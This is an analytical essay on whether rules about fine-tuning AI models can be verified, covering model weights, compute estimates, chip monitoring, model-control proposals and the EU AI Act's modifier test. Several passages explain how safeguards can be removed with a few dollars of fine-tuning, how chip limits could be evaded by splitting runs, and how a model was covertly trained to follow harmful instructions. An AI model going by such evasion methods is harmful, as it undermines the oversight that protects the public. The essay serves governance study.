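# Control of Trained AI Models as a Condition for Verifiable Rules on Fine-Tuning

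## Trained models, fine-tuning and verification

Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained AI model to change its behaviour or abilities. A hospital might fine-tune a general-purpose chatbot to write discharge letters in the house style, and someone else might fine-tune the same chatbot to stop refusing questions about nerve agents. A government can easily write a rule that allows the first use and forbids the second, but someone then has to check whether people follow it. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, that such checking probably requires control over the trained model. Their argument depends on what a trained model physically is, how people change one, and how much an outsider can find out about the model and the changes.

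### Weights and copies

The models in question are mostly language models, the kind used in chatbots. Such a model consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program sets the order in which a computer multiplies and adds, and the weights determine the output. During training, a computer runs the model on a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Everything the model can do ends up spread across the weights, so a developer cannot simply cut out its knowledge of chemistry afterwards.

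The weights are an ordinary computer file. A model with 70 billion weights, each taking 16 bits (two bytes), fills 140 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about 19 minutes. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes but loses some quality. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, estimated that the most capable models take up terabytes and expected them to grow. Their size helps the defender a little, because a very large transfer is easier to notice.

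A copy of a model's weights has exactly the same bits as the original, so it works equally well. An auditor can detect diverted uranium by weighing what is left in the store, but a similar check cannot detect copied weights because the original stays in place. The owner also cannot recall a copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

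Whoever holds the weights also avoids most of the expense, which comes from training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated at the time that running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Besides computing power, the holder needs only the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and might be able to infer it from the weights.

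### How developers change a model

The initial training described above is called pretraining. It produces a model that continues text fluently but is not yet very useful as an assistant, so developers train it further.

Full fine-tuning continues to adjust all of a model's weights, using a smaller and more selective set of examples than the original training. It produces a modified model, stored in a second file as large as the first. Another method, which needs less computation, trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the original weights alone. Most weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, for example, holds about 67 million weights. The best-known kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation, leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The computer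 then uses W + BA wherever it used W before. Together, A and B hold 262,144 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as W.

An adapter counts as a modification here because the sum W + BA is a changed set of weights. An inspector who examined only the original file would find every bit unchanged, even if the computer was running the modified model.

Developers also use reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model produces its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests and to work through long problems in mathematics and programming. It changes the weights of a trained model, so it also counts as fine-tuning in the broad sense. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in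 ability come increasingly from refinement after the initial training. A rule that covered only pretraining would miss these gains. Harack and colleagues divide a model's life into training, fine-tuning and use, but warn that the division is approximate because techniques change so fast.

Online learning means that a developer keeps updating a model after its initial training, regularly and sometimes rapidly. A checker therefore has no finished version to examine. A test on Monday covers only the weights in use that day, and the company may be running different ones by Thursday.

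A user can alter a chatbot's behaviour a good deal without changing its weights, by giving it instructions, documents or tools. A rule on fine-tuning does not cover these changes.

### Using a service and holding the weights

Most people use a model through a company's service. They send text to the company's computers and get text back, while the weights stay on those computers. The company can keep logs, block a user or withdraw the model. It can also sell fine-tuning this way. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training, and the customer uses the modified model without receiving its weights.

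Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on their own machine, remove its safeguards and pass the result on, and the original developer will not know. RAND excluded such models from its study of security, reasoning that guarding particular copies has no value once the public has the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update from an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

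Keeping weights on company computers does not by itself satisfy a sceptical outsider. If a company tells a regulator that a model exists only in two data centres and that nobody has modified it since March, the regulator has only the company's account to rely on.

### Declared and undeclared things

Writers on verification borrow two terms from computer science. The Prover, such as a company, must show that it follows a rule, and the Verifier, such as a regulator, checks. In a treaty, each state usually has to be both. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the ability to check claims about an AI system's development, behavior, capabilities and safety. Its list of open problems includes verifying a model's properties and building models that resist modification.

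Verifying something that the Prover has declared is much easier than verifying that nothing undeclared exists. Syria, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 27 production facilities and a stock of chemicals, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) knew where to send its inspectors. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 facilities, and other states have destroyed all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014.

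The work was complete when measured against Syria's declaration, but for twelve years the inspectors could not confirm that the declaration itself was complete. They had resolved seven of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014. In May 2026, a team visiting undeclared sites found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, that Syria had never declared. The OPCW has information about more than 100 locations, beyond the 26 declared, that may have played some part in the programme. UN News (2026) reported that the find depended on the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's, which opened sites and handed over documents. The inspectors thus needed the Prover's cooperation to find the hidden weapons.

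Harack and colleagues describe three ways to handle this asymmetry in verification. Inspectors start with declarations, because these are limited in number and contain concrete claims. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies, and they count any scarce input that an activity needs. For example, if a country has 100,000 AI chips and can account for the working hours of 97,000, any hidden project must run on the remaining 3,000, unless the country also has uncounted chips.

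*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task along the same line, into checking that declared uses of computing power comply and checking that there are no undeclared ones. However, it covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A good deal of fine-tuning needs far less than that and could easily be done with the unaccounted-for 3,000. Physical sampling would not help either, because a copy of a model on a drive gives off nothing to sample. In Syria, by contrast, a laboratory found a chemical warfare agent in samples that inspectors had taken from decaying buried barrels.

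### Commitments and fingerprints

Cryptography does offer good tools for checking what has been declared. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. A standard one, SHA-256, turns a text file containing only the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. If the word is changed to "Hello", the string begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. A 140-gigabyte file of weights also yields 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash, or to recover an unknown file of weights from its hash.

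This allows a Prover to make a commitment. In January it gives the Verifier the hash of a file and keeps the file. In June it shows the file, the Verifier computes the hash again, and if the two strings match, the file existed in January and nobody has altered it since. (With a file as guessable as "hello", the Verifier could try every word in the dictionary until one matched, so the Prover first adds a long random string and reveals that later too.)

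Harack and colleagues point out that the Prover can commit to a large body of data and let the Verifier choose a small part to inspect. Suppose a Prover commits to 10,000 records of training runs, of which 100 break the rule. If the Verifier picks 300 at random, the chance that it misses all the bad ones is about 5 per cent, and the Prover has exposed only 3 per cent of its records. The Prover has to commit before it learns which records the Verifier will pick. The method cannot detect a run that the Prover left out of the committed records.

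A fingerprint is a value or test that identifies a particular model. The strictest kind is a hash of the weights, which lets a Verifier confirm that the model in use is bit-for-bit identical to one that passed an earlier safety test. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and so does rounding the weights to 4 bits, which leaves the model largely the same. A hash therefore cannot show that an unfamiliar file is a modified version of a known model. A Verifier needs a looser fingerprint for that, such as a statistical comparison of the two sets of weights. Harack and colleagues treat this as a very different problem, because a Prover may deliberately disguise one model so that it looks unrelated to the other.

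With either tool, a Prover could run something else and still show the Verifier a blameless file that matches its commitment, unless equipment that both sides trust made the commitment during the computation. A hash also doesn't show how many copies of the file exist.

### Showing enough and keeping secrets

Provers resist giving the Verifier full access, and some of their reasons are legitimate. Harack and colleagues call the problem the transparency-security tradeoff: information that would prove compliance is often bundled with information a rival could use. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack him. Refusing access is therefore weaker evidence of a violation than it seems. An AI developer's secrets include training data, methods and weights, and giving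 the weights to an inspector creates another copy to protect in another location.

The Verifier also has information to keep secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself contain such knowledge. A Prover that sees the questions in advance can also train its model to pass the test while the model remains dangerous.

The conflict gets worse the more a check reveals beyond the point at issue. Harack writes that developers now generally give outside evaluators only "black box" access, which lets them question the model and read its answers but not inspect the weights or the training data. He would prefer that both sides agree on a piece of code, run it on the private data inside protected hardware, and release only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already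 demonstrated a version of this with private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks existing hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

### Three kinds of rule

What a Verifier needs to see depends on the rule, and three kinds of rule recur in the cases that follow. For any of them, as Baker and colleagues stress, a reliable check that a model stays under a limit does not establish that the limit was well chosen.

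A ban on adding a named dangerous ability forbids anyone to train a model to have it, such as the ability to give working help with producing a nerve agent. This kind of rule is the hardest to verify because compliance means that no modified version with that ability exists anywhere, even among copies the original developer doesn't know about.

A duty to keep safeguards in place requires anyone who modifies a model to ensure that it still refuses the requests the original refused. A Verifier with access to a declared modified model can test this by giving both models the same requests and comparing their responses, but this test does not cover undeclared models. Even an honest Prover has to run the tests, because fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally.

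A duty to report large modifications requires a developer to notify an authority when the training compute of a modification, the number of arithmetic operations used, passes a threshold, but it does not prohibit any modification. An honest developer can comply using its own records, and a Verifier who can account for the large collections of chips has a fair chance of noticing a large unreported run. A dishonest developer might split one large modification into several that each fall below the threshold, so the rule must specify whether successive modifications are counted together. For a model under online learning, counting them together means keeping a running total. The duty does not cover small modifications, even those that remove a model's safeguards.

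## The 2025 Oxford argument that regulating fine-tuning requires control of the model

Harack and colleagues published their report on 3 July 2025. In less than two pages on fine-tuning and online learning, they distinguish two things a government might want to verify. One is that any fine-tuning done on particular hardware follows the rules. The other is that nobody ever modifies a given model in a way that breaks the rules.

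Suppose two states agree that nobody may fine-tune a certain model to help with making nerve agents. If they frame the rule around hardware, they list their data centres, and the Verifier checks every fine-tuning run on the listed chips. As with pretraining, the Prover can submit its data, code and settings before the run, or keep a record that the Verifier examines afterwards. For a model under online learning, the Verifier has to check every update. Harack and colleagues think that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

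A company could pass all of these checks while somebody else modified a copy of the same model on a server in a basement. This would not break a rule that covers only listed chips, but the modified copy would still help with nerve agents. If the states instead apply the rule to the model, the copy in the basement violates it, and the Verifier needs a way to rule out such copies. This is the only kind of rule for which Harack and colleagues conclude that verification "probably requires verifiable control of trained models".

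### The argument step by step

Harack and colleagues state their reasons in a few sentences and rely on points they make elsewhere in the report. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A rule against modifying a given model in some way is a claim about every copy of that model.
2. A small modification needs little computing power, so anyone with a copy can make one on hardware that is too common to monitor.
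3. A computation shows little from outside, so a Verifier who finds a computer still doesn't know whether it is fine-tuning a model.
4. If many people hold copies, the Verifier therefore cannot check the rule by watching computers.
5. The Verifier has to limit either where copies exist or what anyone can do to a copy.

The conclusion depends on what the argument assumes about rules, computing power and visibility, and there are exceptions to each assumption.

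### Whether the rule covers every copy

A ban on a dangerous ability covers every copy of a model, but other rules can be narrower. A regulator that wants 20 named companies to report their large modifications can inspect those companies' records and data centres. It doesn't need to know who else has the weights, because the rule applies only to those companies. Lawmakers can therefore write a narrower rule that doesn't require control of the model, but this leaves some modifications unregulated.

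How close to "every copy" a Verifier must get also depends on how much harm a missed violation would do. Harack and colleagues point out that no arms-control verification is perfect, and cite US Secretary of State George Shultz, who admitted this in 1988 when he defended the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. States even accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A government could similarly tolerate a few stray copies that swear at customers, but it could hardly tolerate even one that might help someone kill thousands of people.

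### How much computing power a small change needs

A common estimate of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is six times the number of weights (also called parameters) times the number of tokens in the training text. The computer does about six operations per weight for each token. About two of these process the token (one multiplication and one addition), and about four work out how to adjust the weights.

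Pretraining a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, say 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 1.5 million times less compute, because fine-tuning uses 1.5 million times fewer tokens.

Baker and colleagues list the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at a top speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and a rental price of $2 an hour. Training is slower in practice because the chip runs at half that speed in the 16-bit number format that developers often use, and it is idle much of the time while data reaches it. A reasonable working figure is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the fine-tuning takes one chip just under three hours and costs about $6. The pretraining takes 4.4 million chip-hours, enough to keep 2,000 chips busy for three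 months, and costs nearly $9 million. Newer, faster chips shorten both runs.

The hardware must also have enough memory for the model, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning needs roughly 16 bytes per weight, because the computer stores several working numbers alongside each one, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 1.1 terabytes. Sixteen H100s can just about hold that, and they finish the run in 11 minutes. Someone who rounds the weights to 4 bits and trains an adapter needs only one chip. Even a model with a trillion weights takes up only 500 gigabytes when rounded to 4 bits, which fits on seven chips. Full fine-tuning of a trillion-weight model on 10 million tokens would take about 42 chip-hours.

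Harack and colleagues give a higher figure, writing that small changes to large open models cost "only thousands of dollars" and that people can modify and run these models on ordinary consumer hardware. The $6 covers a single successful run and excludes failed attempts, data preparation and wages. A small firm or a determined individual could afford either amount.

A small fine-tuning run can disable a model's safeguards, which *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, treats as established, but it cannot produce every kind of change. Teaching a model chemistry that it never learned takes more text, which the fine-tuner has to find. Harack and colleagues suggest that tight control of data on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would make dangerous fine-tuning harder, since the model would start with less knowledge and the fine-tuner would have fewer examples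 to use. They doubt that anyone could achieve this across the public internet and the dark web. The assumption that modifying a model takes few resources is therefore most secure for a duty to keep safeguards in place, and weaker for a ban on adding an ability when the model lacks the underlying knowledge.

Online learning strengthens the assumption. A developer that updated the 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens every day for a year would use only 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, about a four-thousandth of the pretraining compute. No single update would stand out, but the model might behave very differently by the end of the year.

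### What a Verifier can see from outside

Harack and colleagues describe computation as "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable computer can do a given calculation and the same computer can do many others. A satellite picture shows the rough size of a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are fine-tuning a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. They write that it is very difficult to classify the work reliably, even with a good deal of data on how the hardware is running and nobody trying to hide anything.

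The three-hour run needs only one leading AI chip, and the Verifier may not find the computer if it is in a small facility. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and asked at what size of facility each kind of check stops working. They concluded that as facilities get smaller, the search for hidden chips fails first. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to known smaller firms or to owners in China, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

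Verification is more feasible on chips that the Verifier can access. Baker and colleagues think security features built into chips, or devices that intercept data passing between them, might show exactly what code is running, even for small jobs. Approximate methods such as measuring power use would not be enough, because a small violation falls within their margin of error. Even if a Verifier could account for 99.9 per cent of the working hours of 10,000 chips over a month, the remaining 0.1 per cent would be enough for about 2,500 small fine-tuning runs.

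In principle, a Verifier would not need control of the model if every computer able to fine-tune it were governed hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten give some reason to hope for this. So few companies make AI chips that inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a monitored site, and this works even when the forbidden activity needs only a handful of chips. The stock of hidden chips would then stop growing and would shrink as old chips failed. But their analysis leaves out gaming cards and other consumer hardware, which a small-scale fine-tuner is likely to own. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that if consumer hardware can run a model, bringing all such hardware under an authority is "likely infeasible". They were more hopeful about a model that needs more than 64 leading chips, though they still expected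 the task to be very difficult.

### Modifications that need a lot of computing power

The case for control weakens when a modification is large. Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate the model's attempts as well as to train on them, so it takes about eight operations per weight and token instead of six. Suppose a developer gives the 70-billion-weight model a million problems and has it attempt each one 16 times, with an average length of 10,000 tokens per attempt. The run would process 160 billion tokens and take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, more than 20,000 times as much as the small fine-tuning run. Five hundred H100s would need about five days to complete it.

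Chip monitoring might well catch that, whoever holds the weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows how. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and forbid anyone to keep chips with the combined power of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The reinforcement-learning run above would need approval, and its 500 chips would have to be in a monitored building. The small fine-tuning run would not need approval, since the lower threshold is about 2,400 times the compute it uses.

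A patient violator could still get around the limit on chips. Sixteen H100s running continuously reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and finish the whole reinforcement-learning run in a little over five months. A group with ten such clusters in ten buildings would need about 16 days if it could coordinate them efficiently. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss. Reinforcement learning is probably well suited to this, because much of the work is generating text, which requires little data exchange between chips.

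A developer can also copy the result of a large run through distillation, which means fine-tuning one model on the answers of another. If someone collected 100,000 worked solutions from the improved model, at 10,000 tokens each, and fine-tuned an unimproved copy on them, the run would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The copy might not become quite as good, but it could acquire much of the new ability with less than a two-hundredth of the computing power that the original run used.

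| Run on a model with 70 billion weights | Tokens | FLOP | H100 hours | Rent at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $8.8 million |
| Reinforcement learning, as in the example | 160 billion | 9 × 10²² | 62,000 | $124,000 |
| Fine-tuning on another model's solutions | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 290 | $580 |
| Small fine-tuning run | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 | $6 |

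The reinforcement-learning figures are illustrative, and real runs vary a great deal. Few developers publish how much compute they use at each stage of training. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates of total training compute for only some well-known models, including one of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering. If a tenth of that compute went into changes after pretraining, those changes alone would use 40 times the treaty's lower threshold.

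The Oxford argument therefore has an exception for heavy modifications, which matters more as developers put more of their effort into the stages after pretraining. The exception is most useful for a duty to report large modifications, and does little for a ban on a dangerous ability unless the first developer to create that ability also keeps the improved model and its answers from spreading.

### How strong the conclusion is

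Harack and colleagues were right to write "probably", given the exceptions above. Control is unnecessary if the rule binds only certain companies, if the forbidden change needs a large and visible run, or if a Verifier can govern every machine that could do the work. The last condition is unlikely to be met for any model that fits on a few chips. Harack and colleagues say that fine-tuning is "nearly impossible to fully govern" once the weights have spread widely, but that governing some of the hardware might still be useful.

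The two ways of controlling a model, limiting where copies are and limiting what people can do with them, overlap somewhat. Scher and Thiergart discuss encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. The files could then be stored anywhere but used only on approved hardware. They also speculate about keeping one layer of the model in a monitored data centre and running the rest elsewhere, so that nobody could use the model without access to the centre. Both ideas still amount to control over copies, so the overlap doesn't weaken the argument for control.

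Even where control is necessary, it isn't enough. An owner that keeps the only copy in a guarded building can still break the rule by fine-tuning it there, so the Verifier must also check what happens inside. Control has to start when the developer creates the model, because it can't cover copies that leaked before it began. It also applies only to that model, so a violator could pretrain another with the same forbidden ability, or distil one from answers obtained through an ordinary customer account, without access to the controlled weights. To keep a dangerous ability from appearing in any model, a state would need rules on new models as well.

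### Who agrees, and who relies on hardware

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion eight months earlier, when they asked how to verify claims about inference, the running of a trained model, such as a claim that nobody is using it to design weapons. Someone would have to know of every running copy and confirm that each has the required oversight. They thought the most promising method was to secure the weights in a few monitored locations, well enough to defeat insiders, including the state or company that runs the site. Elsewhere in their report they concentrated on pretraining, and suggested that agreements might have to cover later stages of training in the future. Their report is not quite independent support, since Aaron Scher is also one of the 27 people who wrote the Oxford report.

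Most other writers on verification start from chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the usual reasons, that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), proposes inspections of chip factories and AI developers, location tracking for advanced chips, and chips that report unauthorised use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work begins with where the chips are and how people use them, then turns to what the resulting models can do. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison covers only agreements that rely on controlling hardware, and none of the policies it lists tracks copies of a model's weights.

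These writers mostly want to stop or supervise the creation of more powerful models, which takes thousands of chips, so they don't really contradict Harack and colleagues, whose report also centres on chips. Scher and colleagues want people to go on using current AI freely, so it suits them that small runs go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues, who focus on large-scale computing, write that they could verify a rule about 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, because a Prover could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing. A rule that nobody may ever fine-tune a model in a certain way is hard to verify for the same reason.

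### Two ways to control a model

Model location control means keeping every copy in a small number of secured places that the Verifier has checked. Each site needs strict physical controls and either complete isolation from outside networks or a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross unnoticed. The developer can keep the model or transfer it securely to another institution that accepts the same conditions. People can still fine-tune it, but only on site, where the Verifier can check the data, the code and the result. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that methods for confining weights to their training data centre, or to a few others, would take one to five years to develop, and rated their feasibility as medium. The obvious drawback is that nobody can publish the weights. Harack and colleagues treat how far to allow copying as a political question, and accept that strictly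 separating verified from unverified models may be impractical when so many people already use open ones.

The alternative is to build models that nobody can feasibly fine-tune, wherever the copies are. Harack and colleagues would require fine-tuning to take about as much computing power as pretraining a model of similar size. For the 70-billion-weight model, the cost of a small change would rise from $6 to nearly $9 million. A violator would then gain little from having the weights, and chip monitoring would have a fair chance of detecting such a large run. Developers could publish these models, so governments would need to ensure that important ones were safe before release. Early experiments had some success, but Harack and colleagues want much more study of how well the protection survives a capable attacker. The protection would also hinder legitimate work, because users could not fix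 a hazard they discovered and evaluators could not use fine-tuning to reveal abilities that a developer had hidden behind a password. Blocking fine-tuning on only a few dangerous subjects would avoid much of this, if that proves possible.

### Rules on running a model

Harack and colleagues add that rules on inference may depend on the same control. A regulator might require a model to refuse certain questions, then test and approve it. If someone can copy the weights, change them and run the modified model elsewhere, the approval doesn't cover the modified model. Running a model also takes less computation than fine-tuning it, at about two operations per weight for each token. With 70 billion weights, a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than half a second on one H100 at the working speed used above. The small fine-tuning run takes as much computation as 30,000 such answers,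 and even one answer could be dangerous.

They describe two solutions. If a Verifier controls how a model is created and modified, it knows which model is running and can track its use. Otherwise it can control the computers that run models and have them run only models whose fingerprints they recognise. *Beyond Training* favours this kind of check against fine-tuners in particular, because changing the weights changes the hardware's report of which model is running. Harack wrote in 2026 that existing security features in AI chips could let customers know exactly which model they were dealing with. That would help an honest company prove what it is running in its own data centre. Neither solution reveals what people do with a copy of the model on computers outside the agreement.

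## The European Union's rule for modified models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates some modifications of AI models without controlling where copies of the models are. It puts most of its duties for general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, on the "provider". The provider is whoever develops or commissions a model and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning a model may produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when whoever fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. The test now in use comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

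### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities that pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

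If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose at roughly 10²³ FLOP.

A modifier who exceeds the threshold takes on a provider's duties, but only for the modification. They must document the changes for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Anyone who releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation and representative requirements. If the original model had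 systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the open-source exemption does not apply. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

The test applies only when somebody other than the original provider changes the model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pretraining begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that uses online learning therefore never creates a new model under this rule, although it must keep its documentation up to date. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service, the Commission decides case by case which of them made the modification, taking into account who controls the model's weights. Control of the weights therefore helps determine who is responsible,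 but a provider may still publish them.

### What the Commission can enforce in December 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. In July 2026 a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment but did not change these dates.

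The one-third test is the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from another law firm, dates guidelines with the same 10²³ threshold to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another. These are probably the 2025 guidelines, misdated, and the update mentions no change to the one-third test.

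### The test applied to the 70-billion-weight model

Pretraining the model in the earlier examples took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a modifier who uses more than a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, becomes a provider. Reaching that threshold would require training the model on another 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $2.9 million in chip rental. The $6 fine-tuning run uses 1/500,000 of the threshold compute.

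| Modification | FLOP | Against the one-third line (2.1 × 10²⁴) | Against the substitute line (3.3 × 10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²² | 23 times below | 2.7 times above |
| Fine-tuning on another model's solutions | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 5,000 times below | 80 times below |
| Small fine-tuning run | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 500,000 times below | 7,900 times below |

The substitute line has an odd effect. The reinforcement-learning run would make its author a provider if nobody could work out the original's compute, but not if the developer had published the figure. (For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the weights. That might exclude the part of the run spent generating attempts, but the rest would still be twice the substitute line.)

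If compute from successive modifications is added together, someone who repeated the small run every day would need almost 1,400 years to reach the one-third threshold. The Commission does not specify whether it is, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick that advises modifiers to keep a running total as a precaution. If each modification is counted separately, a company could make two of 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, together 60 per cent of the original compute, without becoming a provider.

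### What falls below the line

The test misses most of the modifications that worry people. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. In another experiment, fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets accidentally weakened models' safeguards. Small changes can also make a model more capable. In a study of techniques for improving finished models, most techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

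Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a leading model on hate speech. They point out that if only original providers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot. The one-third test leaves the same gap whenever the fine-tuning run is too small to meet it. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible for modifications below the threshold, but the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider about them. The firm suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. This could work for paying customers, but a provider that adds such terms to an open-source licence risks losing its exemption.

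Lowering the threshold would not help much. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 per cent once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute. They proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning above 15 per cent towards a model's total. For the 70-billion-weight model, 15 per cent is 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, still 225,000 times what the small run uses.

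One recent addition to the Act does cover small modifications. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images of identifiable people. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such content. It applies regardless of how much compute the modification used, so even a $6 fine-tune can violate it. The authorities still have to find the system to enforce the ban.

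### Why the Commission drew the line so high

The Commission wrote that few modifications might currently meet the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking", expecting modifiers to use more compute over time. That expectation is reasonable. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that everything after pretraining may have taken 40 per cent of the compute for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. An outside company that used the same proportion of compute to modify somebody else's model would easily meet the criterion.

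The Commission also wanted to spare small businesses. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot to write discharge letters would gain little from being legally required to act as an AI provider, and the requirement would create a lot of paperwork for the authorities. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of others. In 2023 alone, the number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000.

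An honest modifier can also estimate compute easily, though the Commission accepts that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute in a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, the same work could have triggered the rule for a large model but not for a small one. These reasons are sound if the aim is to keep documents accurate and copyright holders informed, but they have little to do with stopping someone from removing a model's safeguards.

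### How the authorities would learn of a modification

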